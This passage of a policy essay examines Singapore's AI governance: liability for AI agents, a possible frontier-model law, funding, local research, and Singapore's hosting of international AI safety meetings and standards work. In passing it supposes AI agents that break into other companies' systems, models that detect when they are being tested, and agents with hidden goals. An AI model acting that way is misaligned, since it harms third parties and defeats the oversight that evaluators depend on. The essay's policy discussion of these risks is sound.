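Another MP, Cai, asked in May 2026 about strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless (MDDI, 2026). Suppose a bank earns S$300,000 a year from its agent and has taken every reasonable precaution, but there is still a 5% chance each year that the agent will break into another company's system and do S$10 million of damage. The expected harm is S$500,000 a year, which is more than the bank earns from the agent. If the bank pays only when it has been careless, it will keep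 the agent, because someone else bears the loss. Under strict liability, it will switch the agent off or wait for a safer one.

Strict liability would therefore make companies consider whether to use an agent at all, as well as how carefully to use it. It would also discourage some useful uses of agents, particularly at small firms that couldn't get insurance. And it would do much less about a catastrophe, since the damage would exceed what any company could pay.

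Singapore's legal scholars disagree about how far voluntary rules can go. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), has argued that states and companies produced many principles for AI but put far less effort into implementing them. He also recognises that states hold back from regulating because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Lim How Khang is more hopeful that evidence and procurement can partly substitute for a law, while the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law is the most sceptical.

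Chesterman's criticism seems right about the Model Framework. IMDA has revised it several times, but companies can still ignore it. The criticism is weaker for banks, because MAS already has ways to make them comply.

### Whether a frontier law would have anyone to bind

Defenders of the current approach can reply that a Singapore law on how to train frontier models might apply to nobody, because no company trains them there. This is unlikely to change soon. The Business Times reports that in November 2026 the United States introduced rules requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, or to give them remote access to such chips.

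But a law can apply to the sale or use of a model instead. The EU's AI Act binds companies that put their models on the European market, wherever they trained them. Chee (2026) explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that in China, services that regulators think could shape public opinion must register before they launch. Singapore already regulates foreign companies in this way, since the government can order social media services based abroad to block criminal content. CNA reported that Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October 2026, which gives officials a local office to contact.

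The better objection is that Singapore has little bargaining power. It has about 6 million people, compared with some 450 million in the EU. If Singapore demanded expensive tests that no other country required, a developer might not offer its newest model there. Teo's worry that a rigid requirement could make companies share less is a milder form of this objection.

It is hard to say how much Singapore would lose if a developer withheld its newest model. In July 2026 MDDI told Parliament that frontier models were useful for specific purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these were a small part of demand and that capable models were already available for most uses. If so, most companies would barely notice a delay of a few months, but people who look for weaknesses in Singapore's hospitals and power systems before attackers find them would notice. The developer would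 also lose few sales by staying away, which makes Singapore's threat to exclude it less effective.

A modest law would avoid much of this problem. Singapore could require developers that sell frontier models there to provide the safety reports they already prepare for larger markets, and to report serious incidents to Singapore when they report them elsewhere. This would add little cost, so few developers would have a reason to leave. A bank could use the reports to learn about dangerous capabilities that IMDA's risk factors omit.

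Teo is right that criminals who download an open-weight model can avoid a company's safeguards, and even this law would not stop them. Singapore needs strong cyber defences whatever it requires of developers. But the argument that there is nothing to bind supports only having no rules on training. It doesn't explain why companies that sell the models in Singapore should have no duty to report what they know about them.

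### The national strategies and the money

The government's AI strategies have mainly been about adoption. The first, in November 2019, set out national projects in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance, and treated public trust as one of the conditions for success. Wong launched the second, which included a plan to increase the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, in December 2023 at the first Singapore Conference on AI. Launching an adoption strategy at a meeting about the hardest questions in AI fits the one-programme reading, but a shared event is weak evidence for it.

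A 2026 update states that the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", according to MDDI's reply to Yeo. The newest projects are still about using AI. In finance, the government wants AI to detect crime, improve small firms' access to loans and make transactions by agents safe. Five banks are already pooling transaction data securely so that AI models can find scams that no single bank would see. The lending project could help firms with little credit history by using invoices and bank accounts instead of past loans. It will also make the fairness of loan models more important.

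The main published sums are these:

| Announced or begun | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | S$50 million | Trust technologies at the Digital Trust Centre, which later became the Singapore AISI |
| 2023 | S$70 million | Language models for Southeast Asia |
| 2024 | S$50 million | A research centre on online safety, including ways to detect deepfakes |
| 2024 | More than S$1 billion over five years | Computing power, talent and industry development |
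| 2026 | More than S$1 billion up to 2030 | Public AI research, with responsible AI as one priority |

These sums can't be added together, because some of the smaller programmes may draw on the same research budgets as the larger ones. They also cover different periods. Spread over five years, the Digital Trust Centre's grant would be S$10 million a year, about 5% of the newest research plan's annual funding of around S$200 million.

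The British government gave its frontier AI taskforce, which became its AI safety institute, an initial £100 million in 2023. Singapore's S$50 million was much less, worth about £30 million at the time, and also had to pay for research on matters such as data sharing. Britain has a much larger economy, so the gap doesn't prove that Singapore cares less, but it helps to explain why the Singapore AISI has published less on dangerous capabilities.

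These announcements omit several details that would help to decide between the three readings: the AISI's annual budget since it took on that role, the number of its staff who work on severe risks, how much of the S$1 billion for public research will go to responsible AI, and whether any of it is reserved for loss of control or weapons misuse. Singapore does not appear to have a public grant scheme specifically for frontier safety, though researchers could apply to a broader one.

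The missing breakdown matters more because "responsible AI" is a broad label. A project to make loan decisions explainable would count, and so might a project to discover whether an agent has hidden goals. If the government published a list of funded projects with their amounts, outsiders could see which kind it was paying for. Without such a list, they can tell that Singapore pays for research on trustworthy AI, but not whether it takes severe risks as seriously in its budget as in its speeches.

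### The local research community

Most of the relevant researchers work at universities or public institutes. The AISI's technical work is at NTU. Singapore Management University has a group on digital law and individual scholars, such as Lim, who work on assurance. NUS has researchers in software safety and in law, including Tung and Chesterman. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research, a public research body, has a Centre for Frontier AI Research, but "frontier" here refers to advanced AI in general, not to frontier safety.

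Outside the universities, the Singapore AI Safety Hub gives people interested in AI safety a place to work and meet. Groups like this can matter a great deal in a small country, because a student who worries about losing control of AI may not otherwise know anyone who studies it. But a meeting place can't replace salaries and computing power, and attendance at its events would not show how many people do research full time.

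International meetings can make the local community look larger than it is. The first International Scientific Exchange took place during a major machine-learning conference that had already brought researchers from around the world to Singapore. Of the eight academics on the committee that planned the first Consensus, only Luke Ong of NTU worked in Singapore.

Singapore has a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, but it seems to have no target for researchers who work mainly on severe risks and no published count of them. Meeting a target of 40 such researchers would cost S$10 million a year, about 5% of the annual amount planned for public AI research, assuming S$250,000 a year for each researcher, including computing power. They could run the hacking tests that Britain led and try to reproduce other countries' results on loss of control, using open-weight models, which they can use without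 the developer's permission.

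## How much influence hosting gives a small state

International meetings make Singapore's research community look larger than it is, and may also exaggerate the country's influence. Hosting has helped Singapore shape how other countries describe and test AI, especially in Southeast Asia, but it has given Singapore little power over the companies that build frontier models or over the American and Chinese governments.

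### Why small states host talks and write standards

A small state can rarely force a larger one to act, so it benefits from settings where size matters less. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why small states prefer multilateral organisations, which narrow the gap in power between members, reduce the resources diplomacy requires and put some limits on large states. A foreign ministry with few diplomats can't negotiate separately with every government, but it can send a good team to one meeting.

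Standards bodies offer a similar advantage. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each participating national body has one vote, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. The country that writes the first draft also strongly influences what the others debate.

Small states can also promote new norms. *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) describes the Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent states that deliberately did this in environmental policy, conflict resolution and aid. Norway and Sweden were better able to ask others to give more aid because they gave a lot themselves. Singapore is in a weaker position when it calls for mandatory testing of frontier models, because it does not yet require such testing at home.

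Hosts also benefit directly. Switzerland gains experience in running talks and access to powerful people in capitals such as Washington, according to Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?*

A credible host needs access to the rivals and the competence to run the talks. Sources disagree about whether it must also have no stake in who wins. Swissinfo quotes an expert who thinks Swiss neutrality builds trust because the country has no vested interest in the outcome. Zartman and Touval (1985) concluded that the parties accept a mediator because it can produce an attractive outcome, whether or not it is neutral. In their account, mediators usually have interests of their own. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, suggests that the belief in unbiased mediators came from labour disputes, where people had long considered impartiality essential.

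The two views are easier to reconcile for small states. A great power can offer money or threaten to withdraw support, so the parties may put up with its bias. A small state has less to offer and depends more on being trusted. Fraihat (2020), in *Superpower and Small-State Mediation in the Qatar Gulf Crisis*, found that Kuwait helped calm that dispute while the United States made it worse. This is only one crisis, but it shows that a mediator with less power can sometimes achieve more.

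Zartman and Touval distinguish three roles for a mediator: carrying messages, proposing wording, and using its own leverage to change what the parties want. Singapore has played the first two roles in AI safety. The comparison is loose, because the scientists who came to Singapore were not at war and could not commit their governments to anything.

### Who took part in 2025 and 2026

The contributor lists are the best evidence of Singapore's access to rivals. The table counts contributors by their listed affiliation in the 2025 Singapore Consensus and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some rows overlap, and the figures for Singapore and the United States are approximate because several groups work in more than one country.

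| Affiliation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone listed | 113 | 120 |
| Bodies in Singapore | About 20 | More than 30 |
| American bodies, including foreign laboratories they own | About 40 | About 35 |
| Chinese bodies | 15 | 22 |
| Chinese companies | 0 | 5 |
| American-owned developers of frontier models | 11 | 6 |
| Foreign government AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office | 9 | 5 |
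| Groups that campaign about AI risk | 5 | 8 |
| US federal government | 0 | 0 |

The reports put the number of countries at 11 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Chinese participation also grew. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. The 2026 list includes one person each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. This makes Chinese participation more useful, because changing how a company tests its models is easier when someone from that company takes part in the discussions.

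Participation by American developers fell over the same period. Google DeepMind had four people in 2025 and one in 2026, while xAI went from one to none. They may not have lost interest, since the 2025 meeting coincided with a machine-learning conference that had already brought many of their researchers to Singapore. The numbers are also small enough that a few scheduling conflicts could explain the difference.

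The absence of the US federal government matters more. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests unreleased models and would be an obvious participant, but nobody from it appears on either list. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office appear on both. Two contributors in 2026 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry. Singapore therefore had access to American and Chinese scientists, but better access to Chinese officials than to American ones.

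Singapore's influence also depends on how many of these people would have met anyway. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all on the 2026 steering committee, had already taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Singapore added a government sponsor, a wider range of companies and safety institutes, and a detailed research agenda. These additions are substantial, but Singapore did not open the first channel between the two groups.

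Outside accounts of the meetings are mostly favourable, though few are fully independent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* described the 2025 participants as "a global coalition", and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was one of them. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, told Teo that Singapore had been "at the forefront of AI governance", though moderators tend to be polite to ministers on their panels.

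### Who ran the secretariat

Singapore seems competent to host. Its officials brought together 120 contributors and helped produce a long report within about two months of the 2026 meeting. They had also run the joint tests described earlier, so some of them knew the practical problems the scientists were discussing.

The 2026 secretariat had seven members. Four came from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One member from IMDA and one from Concordia AI were also writing coordinators.

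This arrangement balances China and the West better than it balances views about AI. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute both work mainly on the risks of advanced systems. The institute's staff and board also make up seven of the eight campaigners in the table, although Max Tegmark is listed under his university in 2025. A researcher who thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from discrimination might reasonably ask whether anyone on the secretariat shared her view.

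Some contributors work on AI's effects on ordinary people. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems for social harms, appears on both lists, and the Partnership on AI had two people on the second. But they commented on an agenda that others had drafted. Who was in charge of the text helps explain why so much more of the Consensus is about severe risks than about cases like the rejected borrower's.

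The Singapore AISI is less visible than one might expect. Its head, Lam Kwok Yan, is listed under its name in 2025, but nobody is in 2026. Staff of the university that houses it took part, so the institute may have had a role that the list does not show, but IMDA's was clearly larger.

### The ASEAN guide

Singapore's influence on written guidance is clearest in ASEAN. The association published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, when its digital ministers met in Singapore. The guide covers the same four areas and uses the same three levels of human supervision as the early editions of Singapore's Model Framework. A bank in Jakarta that followed it would choose the level of supervision for a loan model in much the same way as a bank in Singapore.

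In 2025, ASEAN added a guide to generative AI that uses the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework. One dimension is research on safety and alignment, so ASEAN's members took up a frontier-safety topic along with the advice for companies. This is some of the best evidence from outside Singapore that its AI governance and its frontier safety research form one programme. As in Singapore, though, the topic gives ordinary companies little to do.

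IMDA's officials want the Consensus to have a similar effect. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they describe it as a common language that could help ASEAN's members coordinate research and regulation. That is plausible, but members would still need money for laboratories, and most have few researchers who could work on the problems the Consensus lists.

Singapore has the most experience in the region, but the guides are voluntary, so its neighbours can ignore them or go further. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, led the creation of a regional AI safety network. In February 2026 Malaysia and Singapore both took part in a separate New Delhi session on international coordination, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises.

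### Mappings and international standards

Singapore has also tried to make AI Verify fit what larger countries use. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a crosswalk, a table showing which items in AI Verify correspond to which items in the American AI Risk Management Framework. The AI Verify Foundation has produced another for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI.

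A crosswalk between AI Verify and the US framework lets companies use the same evidence for both. For example, a bank that has documented who is responsible for its loan model and how it checks the training data can use those records for AI Verify and for an American customer that asks about the US framework. This saves money and gives companies a reason to use a small country's toolkit. But the crosswalk doesn't change either document, and it shows only that Singapore's checks are compatible with US guidance, not that they influenced it.

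A standard that Singapore drafted would be stronger evidence of influence. In April 2026, ISO's AI committee met in Southeast Asia for the first time, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026). IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a trade agency, organised the meeting, and Singapore used it to discuss its proposed standard for testing generative AI. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* reports that the proposal builds on AI Verify, the starter kit for language models and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

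The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red-teaming and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, MLex reports. Singapore has good reason to care, because differences in method distorted its mathematics score in the first joint test with foreign institutes. If the teams had reported their settings in a standard form, they could have found the cause much sooner.

The same rules would help an institute that tests a model for hacking ability, so the standard could serve both responsible AI and frontier safety, but it would not set a limit on how much hacking ability is acceptable. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and they often take years to finish. MLex quotes one supporter of early standards as saying that "impact is measured by adoption", and it is too early to judge this standard by that measure.

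### What praise from the UN and OpenAI is worth

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in October 2026 that every country should build a minimum safety infrastructure. He named the Singapore AISI as a model and also mentioned Britain's work, The Straits Times reports. Gill was speaking at a conference in Singapore and may have been complimenting his host, but he also had a sound reason to choose the institute. A country that borrows or buys its AI can copy an institute that tests models in local languages more easily than one that depends on early access to American models.

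OpenAI mentioned the institute in September in an article about safety standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. CNA reports that Teo found this "encouraging". One section of the article is headed "The United States should lead". According to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026), OpenAI's plan is for a network of national institutes to work together, with CAISI at the centre. Each country would decide whether to write the resulting standards into its own law, and developers would not need permission to release a model.

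Singapore would have a place in such a network and could contribute its language tests. But it would be helping to carry out standards coordinated mainly from the United States, and it might have little say in how the network works.

Teo (2026) reported a more practical kind of influence in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, which opened the second Exchange. She said that research projects prioritised through the Consensus had received offers of funding, but she named no funder or amount. If the money arrives and pays for work that nobody had already planned, it will be better evidence of influence than praise. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the meeting to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

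### What Singapore could not bring about

Singapore signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, but its two most important partners in AI, the United States and China, did not. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* describes them as "conspicuously absent". Several larger countries also signed and had no more success in persuading the two to join, so this is a limit on the whole coalition rather than a particular failure by Singapore.

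On 25 September, the day before Singapore's foreign minister spoke at the UN, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two countries did not need Singapore to arrange either. If the channel works, it will connect the most important pair of governments directly, and Singapore's meetings will matter less for diplomacy.

But governments and scientists need different kinds of meetings. Officials on an incident channel can warn each other about a rogue agent, but they won't work out how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Suspicion between rival countries also makes a third country useful as a host. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow down, Chinese state media called it a disguised attempt to hold China back, according to Exame. Chinese scientists may find it easier to support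 a similar idea in a text they helped write in Singapore.

Singapore also competes with other venues for writing AI rules. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* lists a US-led initiative called Pax Silica, the UN dialogue and a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation as sources of new standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the American regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If developers agreed to obey such a body, it could change their behaviour more than a research agenda could, but they would also have more control over it.

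Singapore's dealings with OpenAI show that it has little power to compel AI companies. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach, which it identified in August and reported on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. K Shanmugam then asked AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Those organisations could therefore still wait a long time to hear about a breach.

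Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set a timeline. He also supported reporting rules in legislation or regulation, which Singapore had not yet introduced. It is easier for a company to support rules it hasn't seen, but his support weakens the argument that a small country can only make requests of companies.

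Powerful parties may also like a host that can't compel them because it lets them stall. *Intervention without leverage*, a statistical study of conflicts within states, finds that weak mediators are more likely when one side has strong reasons to stall. A party that wants to buy time can join the talks, look cooperative and give up nothing. A shift in bargaining power is one of the conditions that makes this more likely, and in AI the balance between companies can change within months.

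An AI developer's attendance at a workshop is poor evidence that it will accept limits. A researcher who attends is probably there to discuss research, but sending one takes the company little effort and earns it a share of the credit for a joint report. A commitment that could harm the company would be better evidence, such as giving outside evaluators access to a model before release and letting them publish what they find.

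### Whether dependence on foreign companies makes Singapore less neutral

Singapore has no frontier developer to protect, so it can credibly claim to have no stake in which company or country leads in frontier AI. But it does have an interest in staying on good terms with the leading companies.

Teo acknowledged part of this problem in her opening speech, listing over-dependence among her main concerns because countries may come to rely on systems that they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". On 20 May, the day after the meeting ended, she announced partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026).

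OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million as its share. Singapore EDB's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* says the company will open its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States and expand its Singapore technical team to more than 200 jobs over the next few years. The laboratory will support work in public services, finance and healthcare. OpenAI's commitment is at least six times the S$50 million grant that funds the centre behind the Singapore AISI, but the two have different purposes and OpenAI is not paying the money to the government.

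The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also contributed to the Model Framework and the Singapore Consensus. So the same company invests in Singapore, supplies it with technology, comments on its guidance and develops models that its institute may one day test. If the institute found a serious fault in an OpenAI agent, an official could delay the report for a few weeks to "check the details", and outsiders would not know why.

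Singapore's dependence on American AI is a serious objection to the claim that it is an independent tester, but a weaker objection to its role as a host. If Zartman and Touval are right, parties care more about what a mediator can deliver than about its neutrality. Good relations with American companies can help, because Chinese researchers have more reason to come if people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind will be there. Most other possible hosts, including Switzerland and Norway, also depend on American AI.

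The rise in Chinese participation seems to support this reply but doesn't properly test it, because Chinese companies came to the meeting before Singapore announced the May deals. It would be stronger evidence if they returned in 2027, after OpenAI had opened its laboratory and American officials had begun to decide which advanced chips Singapore could buy.

The problem with testing is easier to fix. Singapore usually tests models jointly with institutes in other countries, so several governments see the results and it would be hard for any one of them to hide a bad result. For tests it runs alone, Singapore could get similar protection by setting a publication date before each test begins, as in the cybersecurity practice that the Model Framework already draws on. Officials would then no longer have to decide whether a company was too important to embarrass. Some developers might refuse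 to take part, but that would at least show Singapore how much its access depended on staying quiet about bad results.
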